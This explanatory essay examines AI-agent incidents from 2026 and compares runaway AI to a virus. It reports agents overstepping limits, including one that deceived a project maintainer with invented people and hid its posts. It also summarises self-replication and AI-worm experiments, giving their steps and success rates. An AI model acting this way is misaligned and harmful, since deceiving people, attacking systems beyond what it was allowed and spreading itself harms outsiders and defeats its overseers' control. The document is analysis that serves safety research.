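The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident while Anthropic was reviewing its records. AISI was testing seven models in 122 runs on simulated computer networks, and had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%, included such actions, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. These rates are rough, because most of the actions belonged to one long sequence by a single agent.

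In that sequence, the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, a program whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. It invented several people to pressure the project's human maintainer into accepting the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent files to other people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. According to Scientific American, AISI considered this its clearest example yet of an agent keeping up potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without being specifically told to.

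The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The activity lasted from 25 July until 28 July, when the institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within an hour. AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete their task and kept looking for new ways to do it when it proved difficult. Mistakes in the instructions had led some of them to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped their limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not establish when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people.

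### A question about a zoo

The agents in all these tests were told to attack something, so it is perhaps unsurprising that they attacked the wrong things. A Bloomberg column published in Mint described a case with a much more innocent task. Agents running on a cloud platform from the Chinese company Tencent were trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. They tried to evade the map service Amap's defences against automated visitors, and they probed protected systems.

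A volunteer group called Swarmchasers discovered the activity. The group had been looking for other cases after Reuters described thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, trading answers to a timed test on a wiki. In September, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that the group had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites.

Tencent confirmed the zoo case only after the volunteers had published it. The company said the agents came from evaluations of other developers' models and had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior". The volunteers found no evidence that the agents had entered private systems or coordinated in real time. When a *New York Times* reporter questioned the agents, they replied that they were trying to answer users' questions as accurately as possible. That explanation fits what they did, although an agent's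 account of its own motives is weak evidence.

Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the volunteers, explained what was wrong with such behaviour by imagining an agent that is asked to check her bank balance but doesn't have her login details. She would expect it to return without an answer, not to hack into the bank.

### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

News reports often said these agents had "escaped", a word that can cover very different events. Oliver Sourbut, who works on AI safety, distinguishes three kinds. An agent breaks in when it enters someone else's system, and breaks out when it gets past the barriers around it. In a full escape, the model runs on machines that its developers do not control, and they can no longer switch it off.

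OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes and then broke into Hugging Face. The Claude models broke into real-world systems without first escaping a sandbox, because they already had internet access. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* on this point. AISI's agents stayed inside their sandboxes and used the internet access that the institute had given them. The Tencent agents appear only to have tried to break in.

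Nobody has reported a full escape in any of these cases, although researchers have tested in the lab whether models can copy themselves. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI could still shut down the models behind them. It reported doing so by 23 July. It then found another version from the same family still running and shut that down on 29 July.

Even without fully escaping, an agent could leave work that helped others after it stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left and used it to regain control of the software store. In AISI's tests, later agents also reused accounts that an earlier one had created.

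### Outages blamed on superintelligence

After a summer of such incidents, people were ready to suspect AI when computers failed. In November 2026, outages disrupted Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed technology industry contact thought "SI", or superintelligence, could be responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Mullin also said that the outages were unrelated and that he was 98% certain they were not cyberattacks.

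Investigators traced the FAA's problem to a router installation. JPMorgan Chase found a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a shortage of network capacity. Officials and the companies reported no evidence that malicious AI activity was involved.

The evidence in the Hugging Face case came from both companies' records, while Mullin's suggestion rested only on the opinion of someone he did not name. OpenAI found stolen login details among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's own investigation had also turned up the address of OpenAI's software store.

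### Indifference or faulty set-up

People who studied the July break-in disagreed about how to describe it. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* called it the clearest warning shot so far, in response to an article that denied the models had gone rogue. A good deal of evidence supports the denial. The testers had switched off safeguards, told agents to attack computers, and in many cases given them tasks with no proper solution. Anthropic had also told its models something false about where they were. OpenAI attributed its incident to a rare combination of circumstances. It later found that the rate at which its models attacked forbidden systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products.

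But the set-up cannot explain why models behaved so differently in the same tests. At AISI, Mythos 5 caused nearly all the trouble. In Anthropic's later simulation of the booby-trapped package case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would treat real people.

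The hundredfold drop also offers only limited reassurance, because an instruction to stay within bounds can change G, the system's own goal in the scoring formula, while the weight on human welfare remains zero. A system whose only goal was to follow instructions would behave well with the right ones and attack Hugging Face without them. Opus 4.7 may have been like this, because it attacked much less often when Anthropic's researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

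Stopping as soon as it saw that someone might get hurt would be better evidence that a model cares about people. Mythos 5 did stop when it had unambiguous proof that its targets were real, so it does not look completely indifferent. It may have given people's interests some weight, but less than it gave to finishing the task while there was any doubt that the targets were real. A learned rule against attacking real systems would produce the same behaviour, and the experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

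The two explanations are compatible. Faulty set-ups gave agents an opportunity to gain something by harming outsiders, and the models' own tendencies determined whether they took it. Similarly, a student given an impossible exam question might leave it blank or break into the examiner's office, and we would blame the examiner for the blank page but not for the break-in. Better set-ups would prevent many such incidents, but OpenAI admits that, at the scale of its training, it is hard to ensure every task has a proper solution. Agents will therefore keep encountering such opportunities, and safety will depend partly on whether they take them.

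The cases also fit instrumental convergence, since agents with tasks as different as capturing a flag and finding a zoo entrance all sought access they did not have. Mythos 5 also tried to raise money to pay for a phone number. But the agents that sacrificed their own chances for the group did not act as though survival mattered to them. That is consistent with Bostrom's view that a software agent can put its goal ahead of any particular copy of itself, but OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate, and that training alone may explain the behavior.

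None of the investigators found an agent pursuing a long-term goal of its own. The agents worked for hours or days on tasks people had given them, and the known damage was stolen data and compromised computers. These cases are good evidence that capable systems can harm people without malice while knowing they are doing wrong, but much weaker evidence that such a system would seek control over enough of the world to endanger everyone. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the records, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

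## How far a superintelligence resembles a virus

None of the agents in the 2026 incidents is known to have fully escaped. Without a real outbreak to study, we have to judge the comparison by how closely a superintelligence resembles a virus. Writers have also used the comparison to make three different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

### Malware, epidemics and runaway growth

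Taken literally, the comparison means that an AI would itself spread through computers as malware, software built to do harm. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) imagines an "Artificially Intelligent Virus", a malicious program with the abilities of a truly intelligent system, and expects the consequences to be disastrous. He worries mainly about people who would build one on purpose, so his virus is malicious rather than indifferent. He points out that critics who see the dangers of AI as side effects of poor design, which engineers may avoid, do not address machines designed to be dangerous. In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) are also mainly concerned with malice, but they add that a system merely neutral to human needs could do great harm.

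The causal claim is that AI would cause a biological epidemic. The 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety mentions pandemics only as a risk comparable to AI. But Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, made the causal claim when he explained the statement to reporters. According to Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, his list of dangers included people using AI to create unusually deadly bioweapons. The virus in that case would be real, and the AI itself could stay on a single computer.

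A superintelligence is said to resemble a virus in that a small release would grow exponentially and nobody could recall it. Joy had this worry about self-replicating machines. He added that the new technologies would not require large facilities or rare materials, so individuals or small groups could misuse them. The journalist Bryan Walsh makes a similar claim in Literary Hub's *If Planet Death Doesn't Get Us, an AI Superintelligence Most Certainly Will*, an extract from his book *End Times*. He compares keeping an AI off the internet to how medical researchers handle a very dangerous virus, and writes that once it was online "there would be no stopping it". But he expects the AI to get out by exploiting a keeper's weakness, such as greed or fear, which a virus cannot do.

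The scenario depends on the structural claim, which combines the premises about speed and containment. One way an AI might make that claim true is by spreading as malware.

### Six features of a virus

A virus reproduces by entering a cell and using the cell's machinery to make more of itself. An AI would do so by copying its weights to another machine and running them there. The likeness is close, though software has an advantage because its copies are normally exact. However, people do most of the copying of today's models by downloading the ones they find useful, so a popular model can spread around the world without behaving like an infection.

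An AI needs a computer, just as a virus needs a host. But a virus such as influenza harms its host simply by multiplying in the host's cells, while an AI running on a computer does not directly injure anyone. An AI could copy itself to every data centre in the world and leave people alive, though they would be badly short of computers. To kill them, it would have to do something besides spread. So even if an AI spread exactly as a virus does, that would not establish the third premise, that what the system does is incompatible with human safety.

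Viruses change as they spread, because copying errors produce variants and the variants that spread best become common. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) note in *The Selfish Machine?* that most computer viruses reproduce without any such source of variation. Evolution needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. In living cells, DNA copying starts with about one error per 100,000 letters, and proofreading and repair remove nearly all of them. It is unclear whether simple copying errors would contribute much to variation in AI. Yampolskiy compares a mutation to a computer bit that flips by chance, and imagines one such flip turning a friendly system unfriendly. Today's models have no single bit for friendliness, since their behaviour depends on billions of weights together. Variation would more likely come from people retraining a model, or from an AI redesigning its successors,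 and these changes could be much larger than a mutation.

An indifferent superintelligence would resemble a virus only in having neither care nor malice toward those it harmed. Unlike a virus, it might know exactly what it was doing to them.

Many infections spread before they cause symptoms. Yampolskiy describes an AI that similarly hides the danger, pretending to be benign for years and passing every test while it waits to take over. Doctors can learn from earlier patients how long an infection usually stays hidden, but an AI might choose how long to wait by observing what its developers checked. Harm can also go unnoticed without any pretence. In August, Anthropic discovered a break-in that one of its models had carried out in January.

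The last feature is immunity. A body that survives an infection often becomes harder to infect again, whereas computers mostly depend on people to find the flaw that malware exploited and send out a fix. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (Boudry) describes computer viruses as the closest existing thing to an escaped AI. Some alter their own code to avoid detection, but defenders catch up long before the malware reaches every computer, and decades of malware have produced no true catastrophe. That record is reassuring about malware written at human speed, but it is weaker evidence about a superintelligence that could look for new flaws as fast as people repaired old ones, although defenders would presumably have AI systems too. Defenders might also benefit if the superintelligence copied itself exactly. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) observes that clones can all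 share a weakness, which gives an agent a reason to vary its copies.

### Planning, practice and size

A virus cannot plan ahead, so when a drug blocks it, it survives only if some variant happens to be resistant. A superintelligence could plan for a countermeasure before anyone had built it. Hendrycks contrasts AI with a nuclear meltdown for this reason, saying that radiation may spread, "but it's not trying to". Copies of an AI could also divide up work and share what they learned, as the agents on OpenAI's message board did.

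Foresight could sometimes lead an AI to spread more slowly. A virus multiplies whenever conditions allow, but an AI trying to avoid attention might run only a few copies for a long time. People who expected steady growth, as in an epidemic, could then wrongly conclude from a lack of new copies that there was no danger.

An escaped virus descends from ancestors that were good at spreading, an advantage that an AI might lack. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have warned that AI could be close to a "Wuhan moment", an allusion to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry replies that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had been under selection for infecting animals for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has always developed under human control. This is a good answer if an AI would have to evolve the ability to spread, but it is less convincing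 for models that already know how to break into computers, as the agents in the ExploitGym tests did.

A large AI model contains far more data than a virus's genome. The coronavirus that causes COVID-19 has a genome of about 30,000 letters. There are four possible letters, so each can be stored in two bits and the whole genome in about 7.5 kilobytes. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, more than 25 million times as much. It also needs costly processors with enough memory to hold it, so a large model that broke into a million ordinary laptops might be unable to run properly on any of them.

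Joy expected that knowledge alone would be enough, but the most capable AI requires huge facilities to train. Open-weight models come closer to what he feared, because the smaller ones run on ordinary machines. Pistono and Yampolskiy imagine an AI that rents its services to companies over the internet and puts small programs on their servers. Its influence could spread like a virus without its weights leaving its central computers, but people who found those computers might be able to switch it off.

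### When killing the host stops the spread

Natural selection can make a disease milder. Suppose a virus has two strains, and a person infected with either one infects one new person a day. One strain kills its host after two days, so each host infects two others. The other leaves its host well enough to move around for ten days, so each host infects ten. The milder strain will soon be far more common.

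Selection can also favor the deadlier strain if it multiplies faster in the body and infects more people each day, especially early in an outbreak, when many people are left to infect. A host's death also does little to slow a virus that has usually spread before the host falls ill. As Boudry notes, selection acts on how well a virus spreads, not on how much harm it does, although the two are often related.

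Boudry argues that escaped AI systems would not mean the end of the world, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. But parasites and predators need their victims. An AI that relied on people to run power stations and make processors would also destroy itself by killing them. Like Bostrom's machine for calculating pi, it could work this out in advance, without many generations of selection.

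This restraint would last only as long as the superintelligence needed people. Hendrycks points out that selfish people still depend on others to get what they want, and that AI systems eventually might not. If machines could mine, build and repair everything they used, killing people would not deprive them of anything they needed. How soon that could happen depends on robots and factories, so we can't estimate it from biology.

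Boudry mentions that early humans were an exception to the pattern, because they drove several species of large animals to extinction. He explains this as a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and "several large and dumb animals", and expects an escaped AI to face well-behaved AI systems instead. But the exception is a better guide to a superintelligence than the pattern is, because the scenario assumes a similar gap in intelligence. The hunters presumably also had other food, so they could survive the loss of their prey. Boudry's reassurance therefore depends mainly on whether the defending systems would be nearly as capable as the escaped one.

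### Whether selection would make AI selfish

Hendrycks thinks that natural selection will shape AI systems even if none of them escapes. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must leave more copies than others. AI systems already differ from one another, developers base new systems on old ones, and customers adopt some far more widely than others. These conditions don't require genes or an AI that can copy itself.

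Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. His example from nature is a parasitic fluke that infects an ant and, without any ill will, makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it.

He expects competition between companies to favour similar traits in AI. If one firm tells its agents never to break the law and a rival tells its agents not to get caught, the rival's agents will have more options. They will tend to earn more, and other firms will copy them. Agents that are hard to switch off will also tend to last longer. Millions of generations of AI could pass within a human lifetime, so small advantages would have time to add up.

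Hendrycks supports this reasoning with the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average level of a trait. When copies are exact, it reduces to:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here z is the trait and w is the number of copies each individual leaves. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. Suppose half of all agents are hard to switch off, and firms make 11 copies of each of these for every 10 copies of each agent that is easy to switch off. The share that is hard to switch off rises from 50% to 72% after ten rounds of copying, and to 99% after fifty. If firms make 9 copies instead of 11, the share falls to about 0.5% after fifty rounds.

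The equation works equally well in both directions, so Lewontin's conditions do not determine which traits will spread. Boudry and Friederich base their objection on this. They accept that AI meets the conditions, but they compare its development to the breeding of domestic animals. Developers, unlike nature, can look ahead and choose what to copy, and they may choose docility and obedience. They can also borrow ideas from competitors or redesign a system from scratch, which makes the process less like the gradual evolution of a species.

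Hendrycks anticipated this kind of objection in his 2023 paper, where he argues that competition limits what developers can choose. A firm that rejects a profitable but unscrupulous agent may lose to a firm that accepts it, and once society depends on an agent, people may find it too hard to remove. Selecting for good behaviour may also favour agents that hide their bad behaviour. He concludes that the distinction between breeding and natural selection has little use, and that nearly all industrial AI development can count as natural selection.

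That conclusion relies on a very broad idea of selfishness. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret. Such an AI weakens human control, but it might have no tendency to deceive or harm anyone. Boudry objects to this usage with the example of poodles, which people breed to be fluffy. In his view, it explains nothing to add that poodle genes are manipulating the human taste for cuteness.

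Boudry reports a more worrying reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. They argue that developers breed AI for intelligence, which affects whether people can control it, whereas farmers breed animals for traits that don't, such as the taste of their milk. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while greater intelligence lets an agent with internet access do much more.

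The events of 2026 give both sides some support. OpenAI's developers did not want agents that cheated, but the rewards they designed sometimes encouraged cheating. Anthropic's newer models, however, were much less willing than Mythos 5 to take severely harmful actions in a simulation, as Boudry and Friederich would expect if developers select against bad behaviour once they notice it. But developers can't select against behaviour they haven't noticed, and several of the break-ins went undiscovered for weeks or months.

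In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and says that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions. Someone who doubts instrumental convergence could therefore still take the evolutionary argument seriously. But Hendrycks, who makes that argument, expects many competing systems to erode human control gradually, and he argues that an AI obsessed with paperclips would do badly against rivals that weren't. His argument is a reason to expect indifferent machines, but it makes a catastrophe caused by a single AI fixated on one goal less likely.

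Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they went "feral", that is, reproduced without human supervision. Boudry finds it plausible that this will happen one day, by accident or through deliberate release. If the copies varied, selection would then favour those best at surviving. Müller and his colleagues add that efforts to remove them could make the survivors harder to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The first generation would start with whatever traits its developers had given it, and a reader of Boudry's essay suggested that such traits may persist, since feral dogs still wag their tails.

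### Other comparisons

Hendrycks compares selfish AI systems to an invasive species. The rabbits that settlers brought to Australia ate the plants that native animals depended on. Unlike a virus, they did not infect those animals or need them as hosts. Rabbits therefore fit the third premise better than a virus does, because people in the scenario die when a system takes the land and energy they need. Hendrycks makes the same point with gorillas, which are at risk of extinction although most people have no desire to harm them. But rabbits don't plan, and the native animals did not build them or have any chance to test them first.

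Cancer is a better comparison than a virus for an AI that people have already built into their economy. A tumour grows from the body's own cells, diverts the blood supply and evades the immune system, and surgeons may be unable to remove it without damaging something vital. It also lacks the restraint that selection can impose on a virus, since it does not have to reach another host. However, cancer is a poor model of spread because almost every tumour dies with its patient.

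A nuclear chain reaction grows if each atom that splits causes more than one other to split on average, and dies out if it causes fewer. An epidemic has a similar threshold, but the chain reaction is closer to Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine makes the next one possible. However, a chain reaction stops when its fuel runs out, while a superintelligence might find more. Physicists can also calculate when a chain reaction will start, which no one can do for an intelligence explosion. To describe how unprepared people might be, Walsh asks readers to imagine that thousands of nuclear missiles had appeared in 1945, before the Cold War had produced any safeguards.

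Colonial conquest, unlike the other comparisons, involves planning. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than 200 soldiers, then brought down an empire of millions by exploiting its civil war and recruiting local allies. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue that a modest advantage in ability, combined with close coordination, could be enough to defeat humanity. But the Spaniards wanted gold and labour, so they had a reason to keep many people alive, and the conquest took decades. Disease had also weakened the population. Pizarro's success is therefore evidence that a small, well-organised force can defeat a much larger society in crisis, but weaker evidence that it could defeat a healthy, united one.

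## Experiments on AI systems that copy themselves

The comparison between a virus and a runaway AI works only if an AI system could, like a virus, multiply without people's help. Nobody reported an AI doing this in the 2026 incidents, so the evidence that it is possible comes from laboratory tests, which researchers have made harder since late 2024.

### What copying requires

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, distinguish capability (whether a system can copy itself if it tries) from propensity (whether it tries). An AI that escaped on its own initiative would need both. If a criminal released a model with orders to spread, capability alone would be enough, because the criminal would supply the motive.

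A model needs several capabilities to copy itself. It has to obtain a machine, by breaking into one or finding the money to rent one, and move its weights there. Then it must install the right software, fit the copy into the available memory and start it. The copy also needs instructions and the software that lets a model use tools, since weights do nothing by themselves. Finally, it has to persist when the machine restarts or the owner becomes suspicious. The model can spread like a virus only if each copy can repeat all these steps.

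An agent that runs on an open-weight model can download its own weights. Moving the weights of a model such as Claude or GPT is much harder, because the developer keeps them secret and an agent that runs on the company's online service never receives them.

### The first copies

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models had copied themselves without human help. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, the researchers gave each model software for operating a computer and instructed it to replicate. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights produced a separate, working copy in five of ten trials. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion weights, did so in nine of ten. When files were missing or programs conflicted, the models often shut down other programs, restarted the machine or searched it for useful information,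 which the researchers had not expected.

Pan and colleagues also explored two extensions. In one, the model watched for signs that someone was about to shut it down and copied itself first. In the other, it told its copy to make another copy, a process that could continue indefinitely. In a March 2025 follow-up, Air and colleagues report that a Qwen2.5 model with only 32 billion weights succeeded 70% of the time.

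The models in these tests already had access to the place where the copy would go. They had to do what a competent system administrator does when moving a program, which was impressive for models of that time. But an escaped system would also have to get into a computer whose owner did not want it there, and these experiments could not show whether a model could do that.

Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute separately tested the skills an AI would need to copy itself. Their RepliBench (2025) has 86 tasks in 20 groups, which test whether a model can obtain resources, extract weights, set up copies and keep them running for long periods. They concluded that the five leading models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but could do many parts of it and were improving quickly.

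One of these models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups on a lenient measure that counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The measure makes sense for an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but not for one whose first failure would set off an alarm.

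In a blog post on seven models, AISI reported that they were good at dealing with companies that rent out computing power but struggled to set up copies on new machines and keep their access. One task tested whether an agent could deploy copies across a network and whether a copy could then do the same. AISI cautioned that a model able to do every part might still fail at the whole process. A later experiment showed why, as its models often failed when moving from one step to the next.

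### From break-in to working copy

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole process at once. Air and colleagues put a model on one simulated machine and a web application with a security flaw on another. They told the model to break in, obtain login details and install a complete, working copy of a model there. A run succeeded only if the new copy answered questions. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments in all. The results for the first target are below. The number after each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of weights.

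| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
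| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The highest figure, 81%, is for Claude Opus 4.6, which installed a weaker model from another company rather than a copy of itself, because its own weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. The result shows that a model as capable as Opus 4.6 could probably install itself if it had access to its own weights. Air and colleagues treat the figure as an estimate of how well open-weight models might do once they are as capable.

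Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one data-centre processor to run, copied itself in 33% of 48 runs. By a standard calculation, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 48%. It is also unclear whether the smaller model is really better at copying itself than Qwen3.5-122B, because the two used different agent software.

Most models were good at breaking into the target but worse at the steps that followed. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control in 64% of the runs it did not refuse. It then handed the copying to a second agent, which found the model's files in 26% of runs, and 19% of runs ended with a working copy.

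Some agents worked out that the same model was available on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there instead of moving the weights from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this to them. Opus 4.6 did it most often.

The researchers then tested whether copies could make copies. They saved a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B and set it to attack a second machine with a different flaw, then did the same with a third. The success rates were 9% and 6%. With only one attempt per step, the chance of getting through all three would be 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about one in a thousand. But a real system could try again, and each working copy could attack many machines.

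In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain of three copies without help. The researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave the model on the first machine a single instruction. It broke into the second machine, installed itself and passed on the instruction, and the copies repeated this until the fourth machine was running a working model. The researchers stopped the chain there, after 2 hours and 41 minutes. They had chosen the targets beforehand, made sure each had a suitable processor, and arranged for every copy to find its next target under the same name. A single success shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often a model would complete one.

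### A worm in a simulated company

A month later, a team led from the University of Toronto tested how an AI-driven worm spreads through a whole network. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so repairing the flaws they rely on has usually been enough to stop them. The team's worm, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), uses an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine.

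The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and smaller internet-connected devices. They had given every machine security weaknesses common in real companies. In 15 seven-day runs without human help, the worm gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines on average and spread to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. The longest chains reached seven generations, and the average was 5.1.

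Only some of the 20.4 infected machines held a complete copy, because the model needed a graphics processor and the worm installed the weights only where it found one. On the other machines, it installed only the agent software, which sent its queries to a machine running the model. A printer-sized device could therefore help the worm reach new targets even though it couldn't run the model itself.

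The worm also read published security notices during the run and used them to exploit three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended. This suggests that a worm could keep acquiring new attacks after its release, although in this experiment the researchers had chosen machines with flaws for it to find.

Guan and colleagues suspected that small models had done badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked technical knowledge, and that they could make good decisions if given it. Their agent software gave the model relevant information at each stage, recorded its discoveries and split each decision into smaller questions. The ability to spread therefore came partly from software that skilled people had written. An AI that escaped on its own would have to take such software with it or write its own.

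The researchers deliberately left out features that would hide the worm or its tracks. They also limited its spread and withheld details from their paper. A determined attacker might therefore build something more dangerous. But 61.8% is a poor estimate of how much of a real company's network such a worm would infect, because the researchers had planted a weakness on every test machine.

### A model in fifteen television boxes

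The largest models have to run in data centres, where their developers can watch them and switch them off. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether smaller models could instead run on cheap household devices, which are often badly protected. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes several separate experiments, which headlines about the study tended to combine into one.

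In one experiment, the researchers connected 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. None had enough memory for a 26-billion-weight version of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4, so they divided the model among all 15. According to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 400-token answer would take 17 minutes. The researchers had installed the model by hand, so the experiment tested whether such hardware could run the model, not whether the model could copy itself.

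Another experiment tested whether a small model could set up another model on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion weights, tried to get the eight-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 running on nine types of machine and succeeded on eight. Ordinary malware, by contrast, usually needs a person to adapt it to each new type of device.

Qwen3.5-9B also became better at copying itself when it left notes for later copies. The Czech report *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, from Centrum.cz, says the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* likens this to Lamarck's idea that creatures pass on what they acquire during their lives. A virus cannot do this. The notes gave the copies more information but did not make them more intelligent, because the model's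 weights stayed the same.

The experiment closest to self-replication took place on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The researchers planted a worm on one and told it to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. Of the open-weight models, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but could not reliably combine them.

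Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic acknowledged it had not shown an AI spreading by itself across real household devices. The company is also unsure what form such an AI would take. The researchers quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* describe a slow "digital slime mold" living on insecure devices, but also mention a powerful model that breaks into data centres or one that swindles people out of computing credits.

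Anthropic calculated how much computing such a network could do, using a real botnet (a network of hijacked devices under an attacker's control) as its example. The botnet, Kimwolf, infected about two million machines, many of them cheap television boxes. If each group of 15 machines ran one copy of the model, the botnet could run about 133,000 copies. Yet its combined computing power would equal that of at most about 40 AI data-centre processors.

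The study is weak evidence of an escaped superintelligence, because any model small enough to hide in people's homes is much less capable than the best models. Centrum.cz reports that Anthropic compares the network to simple organisms or a swarm of fruit flies. A superintelligence could still escape if small models became far more capable, or if a large model found a way to keep running in data centres without its developer's consent.

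### Whether Anthropic's system was a worm

Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to appear eventually. But in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he calls Anthropic's use of the term "somewhat of a misnomer". A traditional worm puts a complete copy of its code on each new machine, where the copy starts working. Anthropic instead divided a model among many devices, which Bailey says is "not full propagation".

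He expects a real AI botnet to work more like a dropper, a small program that gets a foothold on a device and then installs other code. Each device would hold a coordination tool that took instructions from elsewhere in the network. The Toronto worm already worked partly this way, since its weaker machines sent queries to stronger ones.

Bailey also points out that some worms change their own code and behaviour as they spread. He says an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to do this fully. Anthropic did not attempt retraining, and the closest equivalent in the study was the notes that copies left for their successors.

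The eight-device experiment also supports his main point. GLM-5.2 installed a separate model with eight billion weights instead of a copy of itself, and models of about that size could not complete the process in Anthropic's tests. If GLM-5.2 had become unavailable, the models it left behind probably could not have kept spreading on their own. The experiment therefore doesn't meet the usual definition of self-replication, in which a system sets up a working copy of itself.

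Bailey's objection does not apply to the chain of three copies that Air and colleagues reported. Every machine received the full weights of the model that had attacked it, and every copy except the last attacked another machine. A system could also be dangerous without being a worm in Bailey's sense. Owners would still have trouble finding a model that ran in pieces on their devices. But a copy split across 15 machines would stop if one of them went offline and no spare held the same piece.

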